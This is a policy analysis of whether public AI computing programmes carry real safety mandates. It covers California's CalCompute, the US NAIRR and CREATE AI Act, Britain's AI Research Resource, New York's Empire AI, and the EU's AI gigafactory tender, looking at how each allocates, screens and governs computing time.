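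The better argument for the enacted wording is that access itself could produce safety research. In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted newspaper figures on the gap between companies and universities. Meta was aiming to buy 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academia produced three. Academics with 68 GPUs can't do much to study how large models fail, and a public cluster would remove that obstacle. Whether they then worked on safety would depend on their own interests and on whoever allocated time on the cluster.

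Criticism of the cluster itself is hard to find. SB 1047's prominent opponents included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and the members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. But according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, opponents complained that the bill was too broad and could stifle open-source AI, which is an objection to the duties on developers. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out models by size and ignored how people would use them. Li's views on computing even helped the case for CalCompute. The Senate committee's newspaper extract quoted her warning that the public sector was "significantly lagging" behind industry in resources and talent.

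Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and the cluster. The Senate committee received no opposition to it in time for the hearing, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly added the duties on large AI developers by amendment on 5 September. Because the cluster drew so little opposition, legislators had no particular reason to examine what its purpose clause required.

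### What the law sets up

Under SB 53 the consortium has 14 unpaid members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight. Four of these come from universities, research institutions and national laboratories, and four are experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations. The Senate Rules Committee appoints the last three, from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. SB 1047 had listed similar categories without fixing the number from each.

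None of the consortium's seats is reserved for an AI safety expert. The Legislature had included such a seat in the final SB 1047, which would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with one place for an expert in AI safety and another for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The UC CalCompute Coalition is looking for candidates for the consortium and lists AI safety among the backgrounds it would like for the technology seats. The Secretary could appoint someone with that background but doesn't have to.

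The consortium's report must cover:

- existing public, private and non-profit cloud computing in California
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- how to govern and operate it
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce, and fair routes into it
- any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with companies and other non-governmental bodies
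- how CalCompute can give priority to existing public-sector workers

The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, which seems to rule out a program that only buys researchers time on Amazon's or Google's machines. It must also have staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The law sets no limit on who may donate, so the money could come from the companies whose dominance the cluster is supposed to offset.

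The consortium could still address safety under the items on governance and use. It might recommend, for example, that anyone planning a large training run first submit a testing plan, and that the operator stop the run if the team doesn't follow the plan. SB 1047, a partial model for this, would have required operators of very large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, ask about their business purpose and be able to shut the work down.

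That rule would probably not have applied to CalCompute, because it covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the threshold is about 100,000 chips, far more than a state research cluster is likely to have. The bill also defined the "person" operating a cluster as a private individual, company or other non-governmental body, which would seem to exclude a state department. SB 53 has no duties for cluster operators.

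### The four questions

The safety purpose in SB 53 binds only the consortium that plans CalCompute, not the university or agency that would eventually run it or the people who would train models there. The consortium dissolves when its report goes to the Legislature, before anyone could build the cluster from its plan, so no one would have a duty under the clause by the time a user could train a dangerous model on CalCompute.

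The consortium must design a framework that advances safe AI "by doing, at a minimum", the two things in the table, which are research that benefits the public and wider access. A plan to give university laboratories cheap GPU time, with a preference for medical and climate projects, would appear to satisfy this requirement even if it did not mention testing or misuse. A lawyer could object that "safe" must add something, since courts try not to treat words in a statute as surplus. The consortium could answer that the Legislature itself chose the means of advancing safe AI, and that the plan includes both. The answer looks stronger than the objection, although "at a minimum" allows the consortium to do more.

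No one is required to check whether the plan serves the statute's safety purpose. The Legislature receives the report but doesn't have to approve it or compare it with any safety standard. The consortium also faces no penalty if the plan falls short. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue large private developers, but that power is in another part of the act and doesn't cover the consortium. Legislators who disliked the plan could refuse to fund the cluster, which is a real sanction, but they could do that for any reason.

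CalCompute therefore has a purpose clause but no safety mandate. The February 2024 text came closer because it included a specific process for evaluating harms and required a department to send the Legislature a progress report every year. It still would not have qualified as a safety mandate, because the department faced no consequences for neglecting the safety work.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

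Even these modest duties are not in force, because the CalCompute section takes effect only when the Legislature appropriates money for it, and SB 53 provided none. StateScoop reported in 2026 that the state had left the cluster out of its budget. The UC CalCompute Coalition listed the appropriation as pending in March and said in May that the consortium had not yet been appointed. In August, the entry for *Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* in the state's register of agency reports showed a deadline of 1 January 2027, with no filing date and no report.

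There is no known appropriation since then. The consortium has no members, so it has produced no official draft and held no hearings. The Coalition is researching all seven topics on its own initiative. This could save the consortium some time, but the work has no official standing.

The deadline will almost certainly pass without a report. This won't break the law, because the duty to report also depends on funding. If the Legislature funds the consortium in 2027, the deadline will already have passed, so legislators will probably have to set a new one. The same bill could require the consortium to include a safety review in its rules for choosing projects, or restore the 2024 clause on downstream harms.

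## The US National AI Research Resource and other public research computers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is further along than CalCompute. Since January 2024, its pilot has given researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models supplied by federal agencies and companies. NAIRR does not train its own models, so it can affect AI safety mainly by deciding who uses the computers, for what, and on which terms.

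### How allocation can carry a safety duty

Suppose a university team applies for 200,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour) to train a model on viral genomes. The team hopes to predict which strains will spread, but the same model might help someone design a more dangerous strain.

The people who run the computer can act at several points. Their rules on topics determine how the application ranks. A programme that favours medicine would probably rank it highly, while one that sets time aside for safety research would give some of its hours to people who study how such models could be misused. During screening, a reviewer who knows the field could tell the team to leave the most dangerous sequences out of the training data, or could turn the application down. Once the work is under way, the team might have to test the model for misuse and report the results before publishing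 the weights.

Reserving computing time for safety research doesn't replace screening projects, because a programme that sets aside a tenth of its hours can still run a dangerous project in the rest. A programme that screens every project, however, may not produce any safety research. Cutting off a team's computing time is also a weak penalty once the team has the model's weights.

### The 2023 plan

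In 2020 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, to set up a task force on a shared computer for AI research, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years and set four goals for NAIRR: to spur innovation, bring in more diverse talent, improve capacity and "advance trustworthy AI". The task force said wider access could help several fields, including AI safety, auditing and bias mitigation, but it didn't reserve any computing time for them.

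A non-governmental contractor, the Operating Entity, would run NAIRR from day to day. Federal agencies would allocate some of the computing credits, and the contractor would award the rest through peer review. Its staff would check small requests, worth about $1,000, within two weeks. Larger requests would go to quarterly panels and need a fuller proposal covering the work, its funding and the computing required. The task force didn't propose a safety review that scaled with the size of the request, although it could easily have included one with more questions for bigger training runs.

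It did propose an ethics review, with an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people to help write the criteria for judging proposals, look at how researchers used their awards, and handle complaints. The criteria were to cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The virus model might meet all of them, since it need not involve anyone's personal data. The board's remit also included "AI risks and blind spots", so its members could have raised biological misuse, but as advisers they would have had no power to stop a project.

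The task force also recommended the Five Safes, a framework for protecting confidential data through safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The name is misleading in this context because "safe outputs" means that researchers can't export private records, not that a model behaves safely.

Users would have had to take training every year, and the operator would have published a register of projects with their data, methods and expected results. An outside biologist could have found the virus project there and objected. The task force asked the operator to report the percentage of computing time spent on environmental research, and the operator could have collected the same figure for safety just as easily.

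### The pilot and its first theme

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI directed NSF to start a pilot, and the first call for proposals reused the order's wording. Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*, reported that the call invited projects "focused on forwarding safe, secure and trustworthy AI", with a deadline of 1 March 2024. It gave second priority to proposals on health care, the environment and education. This preference applied to one round, and NSF could drop it in the next.

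Katie Antypas, director of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, said at the launch that an external ethics advisory committee would run an evaluation process, according to IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*. This is less than the task force had described, because it doesn't specify what the committee would evaluate or what it could do about a bad result.

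The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* told its staff about a later call, which accepted projects in any of the pilot's focus areas, including AI methods for scientific discovery and open-source models for specific applications. Applicants had to be based at American universities, non-profits, public bodies or small companies with federal grants. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warned that NSF would not consider requests from personal email addresses. These checks exclude people without an eligible affiliation, but the virus team would pass them.

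### How much time went to safety research

NSF's announcements give the number of projects but not the share that went to safety, so any figure is an estimate. The first round gave 35 projects access, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) named seven of the topics. One, the safety and security of language models, is plainly safety research. Three are about protecting data: privacy and federated models, privacy-preserving synthetic data, and the security of medical images. The other three are permafrost mapping, aquatic science and agricultural pests.

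If the seven topics were typical of all 35 projects, about five projects (14%) would count as safety research on a strict definition, and about 20 (57%) on one that includes privacy and data security. The topics may well not be typical, because a press office picks examples to show variety and several projects could share one topic. But the gap between the two figures comes mostly from the definition, so a programme with a 20% safety quota could meet or miss it with the same projects.

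The first round is also weak evidence about the pilot as a whole. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF, and the 35 in the first round make up only about 4% of them. The share of safety projects among the rest is unknown. Finding it would require sorting the abstracts on the pilot's website by main topic and weighting each project by its GPU hours, because a team that tests a finished model may need a hundredth of the computing time of a team that trains one.

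### The CREATE AI Act and its lost safety share

Legislators from both parties have tried to give NAIRR a statute of its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer introduced that March, had the most detailed safety terms of any NAIRR document. The head of a new NSF office, acting through the director of the contractor, would have had to:

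- set requirements on privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness for AI systems that people develop with NAIRR, review applications on those matters, and audit the research
- give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects with a primary focus on those topics
- put such projects first when demand exceeded supply

The bill contained something close to a safety mandate, naming the responsible official and the duties. A committee of federal agencies would have evaluated NAIRR at least once a year and published the results. The NSF office would also have assessed the contractor every year and replaced it if it performed unsatisfactorily, a serious penalty for an organisation whose business is running the resource.

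The drafting had two large gaps, however. "Significant" could mean 5% or 40%. And the list of favoured topics ended with "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest", so an operator could have filled the whole quota with projects such as flood forecasting and cancer research, and none on AI safety. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, in line with the topics before it, but it is unclear who would sue. The audit clause was also vague, because it required the operator to audit research but did not state what would happen to a team that failed.

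In June 2026 the House Science Committee replaced the bill's text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which omits the reserved share, the priority in the ranking, the review of applications and the audits. It also omits one of NAIRR's four original purposes, supporting the testing and evaluation of AI systems. The contractor must still train new users on safety, among other subjects.

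The 2025 bill directed officials to review NAIRR's resources (its computers, datasets and models) for ethics and privacy concerns. The substitute is broader in one respect, adding security, safety and civil rights to that review. But officials must conduct it "pursuant to section 5603", which deals with eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security and contains no safety standard. The review also covers only what NAIRR offers to researchers, not what they make with it.

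The House Science Committee described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", which doesn't explain the cuts. The committee used the same phrase for every substitute text it listed from that session, so it was probably a stock label and not an attempt to hide anything. Members may have wanted safety work to go elsewhere, but this is a guess based on their approval, in the same session, of a bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. CAISI's own testing wouldn't replace independent academic research.

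Obernolte still presented the bill as a way to give researchers what they need "to develop safe and trustworthy AI", as quoted in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). A Senate version is also pending, and its sponsors use nearly the same phrase in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Obernolte used the phrase after the safety share had been removed from the House bill, so it is weak evidence of what a bill contains.

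### The AI Action Plan and the operations centre

NAIRR continued under President Trump, although he rescinded the order that had created the pilot. His administration's strategy of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR. This proposal appears under the heading of open-source and open-weight AI, as a way to get computing power to academics and start-ups. The plan also covers safety research, with sections on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and evaluations. Those sections give tasks to NSF, CAISI and the military research agency DARPA but don't mention NAIRR.

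NSF's call for an organisation to run the resource, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), changed the task force's fourth goal from advancing trustworthy AI to advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust". The new wording is better in one way, because interpretability is an identifiable field of safety research, while "trustworthy" can mean almost anything. But the document didn't set aside any computing time for the new goal. NSF asked for measures of success tied to all four goals, then suggested counting users, patents, start-ups, jobs and conference papers, none of which would measure progress on interpretability.

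The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the five-year, $35 million award and will run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, repeats the goal on interpretability, security and trust, but NSF's announcement omits it and doesn't mention safety. The pilot had been due to end in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026) but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. As of late 2026, NAIRR has an operator and a budget for coordination but no statute or safety mandate.

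| Document | Wording on safety | Effect on who gets computing time |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Task Force report, January 2023 | "Advance trustworthy AI" | Ethics criteria for proposals; no reserved share |
| First pilot call, January 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" | Preference in one round |
| CREATE AI Act as introduced, March 2025 | Safety among several favoured topics | A "significant percentage", and priority when time is short |
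| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None in the passages on NAIRR | None |
| NSF call for an operator, September 2025 | "AI interpretability, security, and trust" | None |
| CREATE AI Act substitute, June 2026 | Safety training; review of resources | None |

NSF could still create a mandate without waiting for Congress. The San Diego centre has a year from the award, until around September 2027, to submit a plan for taking over allocations. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and adjust its funding accordingly. If one of the agreed milestones were a stated share of GPU hours for safety research, the centre would have a measurable duty, NSF would check whether it was met, and the result would affect the centre's funding.

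### The UK and New York

Britain's AI Research Resource is a small group of government-backed supercomputers. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The resource is part of a £1 billion government commitment to expand the country's computing capacity twenty-fold in five years, according to the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025).

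Applicants can choose between several routes. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a Gateway route of up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, which is about five chips running continuously, and a route twice that size for smaller companies. The largest awards, of up to 1.4 million GPU hours (about 160 chips for a year), are for projects that fit the government's "AI for Science" priorities. Startup Mag describes another route, for innovators, in which assessors consider "ethical and responsible research issues" and use a partial lottery to choose among middle-ranking applications.

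UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research and engineering biology among the topics for its largest awards, but not AI safety. The UK government's 2025 *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* had a different list, which included fundamental AI research and "AI for defence and national security". A safety researcher could have applied under fundamental research, but would have had to compete with robotics, which the call emphasised. An independent panel judged applications on criteria that included ambition and fit with the priorities.

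The best-known safety preference in the British system is for an institution, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised the researchers there priority access to the new machines. This arrangement avoids most arguments over definitions, since the institute's staff decide which of their experiments need the time. But the government didn't say how many hours the promise covered, and priority for a government institute doesn't help a university team that studies the same problems.

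The British figures also suggest how dangerous a model from such a computer could be. On H100-class chips at full speed, 1.4 million GPU hours come to about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, and chips rarely run at full speed. A rule aimed at large general models would therefore miss nearly everything on these machines. Specialised models are the greater worry. A biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size, and engineering biology is one of the favoured topics, so screening by subject would catch more than screening by size.

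New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes whose researchers share a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The state set it up for research in the public good. That purpose is a theme, like NAIRR's, and the state doesn't appear to have announced that any share of the computing is reserved for safety.

None of these programmes has published a share of computing time reserved for safety research. Britain has made a promise to one institute, while NAIRR and Empire AI have research themes. The only reserved share was in a bill that a committee has since rewritten.

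### Should safety have its own share?

A reserved share would protect safety research from changing priorities. NAIRR's first call favoured safe and trustworthy AI because the president's order did, and later calls dropped the preference without anyone having to repeal it. A share set by statute would last until Congress voted to remove it. It would also give outsiders a number to check, which none of NAIRR's present safety goals does.

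Panels that judge all subjects together tend to favour work with a clear practical benefit, such as designing a better battery. This can put safety research at a disadvantage. A safety team may use 500,000 GPU hours retraining a model in twenty ways to see whether a hidden fault survives, and find that it doesn't. That result is useful to every developer but hard to publicise. Academics could ask AI companies for computing time instead, and some do, but they would then depend on the firms whose models they want to criticise.

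Other subjects would lose a modest share of computing time. A computer with 5,000 GPUs provides about 44 million GPU hours a year, and a tenth of that would support three projects of the largest British size or over 400 of the smallest. Setting time aside would not be new for research computers either. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the operator's leadership to reserve 5–10% of all resources for urgent or unusual needs.

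However, a quota can fill up with weak projects. If only a few good safety proposals arrive, the operator must either approve poor ones or leave expensive chips idle while researchers in other fields wait. Once hours are reserved for "safety", a team that wants to make its image classifier more accurate will also describe the work as robustness, and the first-round estimate suggests how much room the definition leaves for this. Some safety research doesn't need much computing. It may instead need skilled people, or access to the internals of a company's model, which no public computer can provide.

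Governments can also change how they define trustworthy AI. The AI Action Plan calls for federal agencies to buy only models "free from top-down ideological bias". An administration that saw this as the core of trustworthy AI could give the reserved hours to projects that measure political slant without violating the text of the 2025 bill. It would have less influence over the allocation if a panel of scientists made the decision.

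That last objection is weaker than it looks, because politicians already influence the panels' choices. British officials chose fusion and materials science before any reviewer saw an application, and under the task force's plan, federal agencies would have allocated part of the computing time themselves. Reviewers mostly rank projects within limits set by others. Leaving safety off the list is also a choice of topic, and it disadvantages safety researchers regardless of how good their proposals are.

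On balance, reserving a small share of computing time for safety research seems worthwhile if the rules define that share narrowly and release unused hours. An operator could set aside 5% of its GPU hours for research on dangerous abilities, loss of control, and methods of testing or understanding models, and hold those proposals to the same quality threshold as all others. Hours not claimed by good proposals by midyear would return to the general pool. Someone who knows biology would still need to screen the virus team separately.

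## What the EU requires of AI gigafactories

The European Union plans to support up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres big enough to train and run the largest AI models. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies would build and operate them, and the EU would contribute by buying computing time. As a customer, the EU can influence safety by choosing among bidders and attaching conditions to its money.

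The buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries acquire supercomputers. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, dated 28 July 2026, sets out the terms. The Joint Undertaking wants four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of consortia | 4 | 3 |
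| Minimum size in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

For comparison, JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI Factories, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips.

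### What the public money buys

The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment, so a large site would need to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to qualify for the full €1 billion. The EU pays in instalments over five years and in return gets a guaranteed share of the machines' running time, known as access time. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution.

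Before the call, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking issued guidance that set the same 17% ceiling on a host country's contribution. Under those terms, public bodies would pay for at most about a third of the equipment, and commercial customers would use most of the machines. A safety condition that applied only to the public share would leave most of the computing uncovered.

Most of the public money is still uncertain. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) put the amount committed so far at about €1 billion, which matches the EU's phase 1 payments for all seven sites. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

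### Safety in the underlying law

The scheme's legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2026/150, which the Council adopted in January 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, had to consult the European Parliament but didn't have to follow its advice.

Parliament gave its opinion on 17 December 2025. In the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) warns that the next frontier models may present "new societal risks" as they approach human abilities. It adds that regions able to develop such models "sustainably, safely and at scale" would lead in innovation, promote trust and attract talent. The same recital in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a compromise draft from three weeks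 earlier, includes "at scale" but not "safely" and doesn't mention societal risks. Both drafts credit the EU with "setting guardrails" for AI.

Parliament argued for safety largely on commercial grounds, saying that building models safely would bring leadership and talent. Its two phrases were in recitals, which impose no duties, so they couldn't require anyone to test a model, whatever the Council did with them.

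The articles of a regulation are binding, and those in Parliament's text mostly concern infrastructure. The Joint Undertaking would have had to ensure that every gigafactory met standards on cybersecurity, data protection and interoperability. It would also have reported each year on how much capacity went into developing large European models, how many new ones appeared, and how sustainably the sites used energy and water. The count of new models would not have excluded unsafe ones, such as a model that helped criminals write malicious software.

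The final regulation follows the Council's draft on several points where it differed from Parliament's. Its definition of a gigafactory omits Parliament's minimum of 100,000 chips. It restricts organisations from non-participating countries only where they threaten the EU's strategic interests or security, whereas Parliament would have kept them out of consortia unless the European Commission made an exception. The regulation also includes the joint purchasing scheme the Council added. From Parliament's text, it keeps a public governance body for each site that can veto some foreign customers and changes of ownership.

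Parliament also expected the Joint Undertaking to own part of the machines it helped pay for. The final regulation lets it either contribute directly to the equipment or buy computing time, and in July it chose to buy time. The public money therefore serves as "guaranteed demand", in the words of *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future. This weakens public control somewhat, because a customer has only the rights in its contract and cannot set rules for the machines as an owner can.

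### What "secure and trustworthy AI" covers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking requires each gigafactory to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI" and a trusted environment "governed by European values and law". Someone reading this might expect requirements about the models that customers train there. Bidders must instead give three assurances:

- Data in the site's core operating environment stays within the legal boundaries of the EU.
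- The site's core operations and governance are subject to the jurisdiction of the EU or a member state.
- The infrastructure is independent of third-country entities, and nobody can use foreign law to gain unauthorised access.

In the terms used here, these are assurances about sovereignty and security. For example, they should prevent a foreign court from forcing a cloud company to hand over patient records that a hospital has stored at a gigafactory. They should also help protect unreleased model weights from theft, but they do not limit what a customer trains or releases.

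Two other provisions relate more closely to the behaviour of AI. One requires the consortium to carry out the project in compliance with the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. The Act's duties for large general-purpose models fall on the developer with or without this clause, and a consortium that only rents out machines is not the developer of its customers' models. The clause could add a contractual penalty if the consortium itself broke the Act, for example with a model that it hosted and offered to users.

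The other provision is in the list of services. Layer 1 gives expert teams direct access to the machines. Layer 2 adds ready-made software for building and training models. Layer 3 offers finished services, such as a hosted model that translates documents, and includes auditing tools and "AI guardrails for safety and compliance". A guardrail is usually a filter on requests or answers. If a town council used a hosted chatbot to answer residents' questions, a guardrail might stop the chatbot from giving someone instructions for making a bomb.

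Public buyers will get these guardrails, since Layer 3 makes up about half of the computing time they will initially buy from the medium sites and two-fifths of what they will buy from the large ones. But the Joint Undertaking expects Layer 3 to appeal mainly to public administrations and small firms. A company training a frontier model would use Layer 1 or 2 and have to supply its own safeguards.

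The public case for the scheme has been about independence more than safety. In a September 2025 speech quoted by Open Future, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence" and mentioned the gigafactories as support for start-ups. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's launch announcement (2026) promises sovereignty, competitiveness and affordable computing but doesn't mention AI safety.

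Any promise that AI from these sites will meet European safety standards therefore depends on the AI Act. The Act would probably not reach every model, because its duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer offers a model in the EU. A foreign company could train a model at a gigafactory, sell it only in Asia and largely avoid those duties. A contract could close this gap by covering everyone who uses the machines. The Joint Undertaking will sign a framework contract with each consortium, setting the general conditions for hosting and operating the site, including the quality of service. When it explains how operators should screen users, it cites only one article of that contract, I.18, as a basis for controlling access by third-country entities.

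### How evaluators choose the winners

Before comparing bids, the evaluators check whether each bidder can do the work. A bidder needs an average yearly turnover of more than €200 million. It must have built a data centre or AI facility of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years, run one, and earned at least €5 million by selling such services to a range of customers. None of the required experience involves evaluating AI models.

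Each bid must also meet minimum requirements on sovereignty, energy supply and computing capacity. Evaluators reject any bid that doesn't, and the winners must keep meeting the requirements throughout the contract. A consortium that planned to process its operating data in Singapore would be rejected. The minimum requirements don't oblige a consortium to test models for dangerous capabilities or to make its customers do so.

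The remaining bids receive a quality score out of 100, and any below 60 are eliminated. Technical quality makes up 40% of the score, financial feasibility 40% and potential impact 20%.

Technical quality has eight parts. The first covers the project's objectives and design and is worth up to 8 points. Here the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking asks evaluators to put "a critical focus" on sovereignty and security. They will look at EU jurisdiction over data, physical protection, backups and disaster recovery plans. The AI Act also appears here, in a sentence about keeping data within the EU's legal boundaries, which is odd because the Act mainly regulates AI systems and models. An evaluator could read the sentence broadly and credit a consortium that offered to help customers comply with the Act, but a bidder would be taking a chance by spending much effort on this.

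The scheme's design gave trustworthiness a modest role from early on. The European Parliament's text grouped "security, trustworthiness and user orientation" in a single selection criterion on quality of service, one of three under potential impact. In the July tender, potential impact as a whole counts half as much as financial feasibility. If the evaluators keep Parliament's arrangement, trustworthiness can't often decide which bid wins, and a bidder could earn credit for it with reliable service and good cybersecurity.

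A formula then combines the quality score with the site's size, its service level and the hourly price of using its chips, which favours large, cheap sites. A consortium that hired people to review risky projects would have to recover the cost through its prices, and would gain only if the evaluators rewarded the review.

The host country can't influence the selection in favour of a safer bid. According to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's earlier guidance, member states have no role in evaluation or selection, partly to keep the competition fair. A government must promise its money before it knows which consortium will get it.

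### Screening users

Each site must have a "robust screening mechanism" for people and organisations that ask for access. The screening covers all the computing at the site, including any that a large customer resells.

Bidders design the screening mechanism themselves and describe it in their bids. One consortium might ask customers for proof of identity and a list of owners. Another might also ask what kind of model they plan to train, what dangerous abilities it could have and how they will test for them. Either approach could be described as robust screening. The stated concern is with the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy and security, which suggests asking who the customer is, but "security" is broad enough for a consortium to justify asking about biological weapons or cyberattacks too.

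The Joint Undertaking also has rules for "dual-use" work, which has both civilian and military applications. A team that simulates attacks on the electricity grid, for instance, would need stronger physical and digital security, in line with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. These measures protect the results from spies and saboteurs. They don't involve judging whether the team should run the simulation or what it may publish.

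### What the Public Governance Body can veto

Each gigafactory will have a Public Governance Body, which in the European Parliament's text consists of representatives of the Commission and the countries that help to pay for the site. The consortium needs its approval for:

- access agreements with third-country entities that raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security
- substantial changes to the legal, financial or ownership structure of the site
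- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

The veto over foreign customers could work as a safety check. If a company from outside the EU wanted to train a model that looked capable of helping terrorists, the body could reasonably treat this as a threat to the EU's security and refuse. But the veto depends on the customer's nationality, so a European company wouldn't need the body's approval to train an equally dangerous model.

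The power over strategic purpose is less useful for this. It might apply if a consortium turned a general-use site into a weapons laboratory, but a single training run, even a very large one, is what a gigafactory is for.

The body will also monitor what types of users a site has and how well the screening works. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking says the body "may suggest" additional measures if it finds the screening too weak. A consortium can decline, but one that hopes for several hundred million euros more would probably listen, because the body's members represent governments that will decide whether to pay for the second phase.

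### Latitude for large cloud companies

The Joint Undertaking estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, and it wants the sites to be commercially viable. It therefore lets consortia sign up anchor customers (large buyers that commit early to a share of the capacity). These may include "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies, which are mostly American.

An anchor customer may keep "operational autonomy" over its part of the machines and the services it sells from them. It is responsible for its own data governance, and the site's general conditions on sovereignty and keeping data in the EU may not apply to its services. An American cloud company could therefore rent 20,000 chips in a European gigafactory and run them largely as it runs its data centres elsewhere.

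User screening is the exception, and applies "in full" to an anchor customer's end users, whatever the commercial arrangements. This may be hard to reconcile with the customer's autonomy in practice. Cloud companies have thousands of clients, often treat their names as confidential, and may let them start work within minutes. A consortium that depended on one such company for much of its income would struggle to demand details of each client's plans. The likely compromise is for the cloud company to screen its clients and the consortium to check the procedure periodically.

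### A firm books a frontier training run

Suppose a company in Lyon wants 30,000 chips for three months to train a general-purpose model that would compete with the world's best. How the company gets its computing time determines who could ask about the model's risks.

| Situation | Who may ask about risks | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company rents directly from the consortium | The consortium, if it designed its screening to cover risk | Before it grants access |
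| The company rents from a cloud company at the site | The consortium, through the same screening, and the cloud company under its own terms | Before access, and later if the cloud company's terms allow |
| The company gets time from the public share | The Joint Undertaking or the country that bought the time | Before it allocates the time |
| A foreign owner controls the company and raises security concerns | The Public Governance Body | Before the consortium signs the access agreement |
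| The company offers the model in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | When the AI Act allows |

If the Lyon company rents directly, it may face only questions about its identity and ability to pay. Because the company is European, the Public Governance Body would not need to approve the rental. Any questions about dangerous capabilities would depend on what the consortium wrote in its bid.

Officials have a better opportunity to require testing when developers take the public route. A training run of this size needs a large block of machines at once, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking expects consortia to try to provide one when the public buyers require it. An official therefore has to request the block and will know about the run in advance. The Joint Undertaking's guidance lets countries manage and allocate their own share, so France could refuse to request the block until it had seen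 a testing plan. This matters most for schemes that give developers free computing time to train open frontier models.

Timing is a problem on every route because access screening happens before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Developers often discover abilities partway through a run or in the tests that follow it. An honest applicant in Lyon could say in January that it didn't expect the model to be good at finding software flaws, learn in March that it was wrong, and have moved the weights elsewhere by April. Screening would catch this only if it also required the company to test at set points and report the results.

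### Bidding since July

In October 2026 the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December because no bids had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids may not be very significant, since companies rarely submit a bid worth billions three weeks early.

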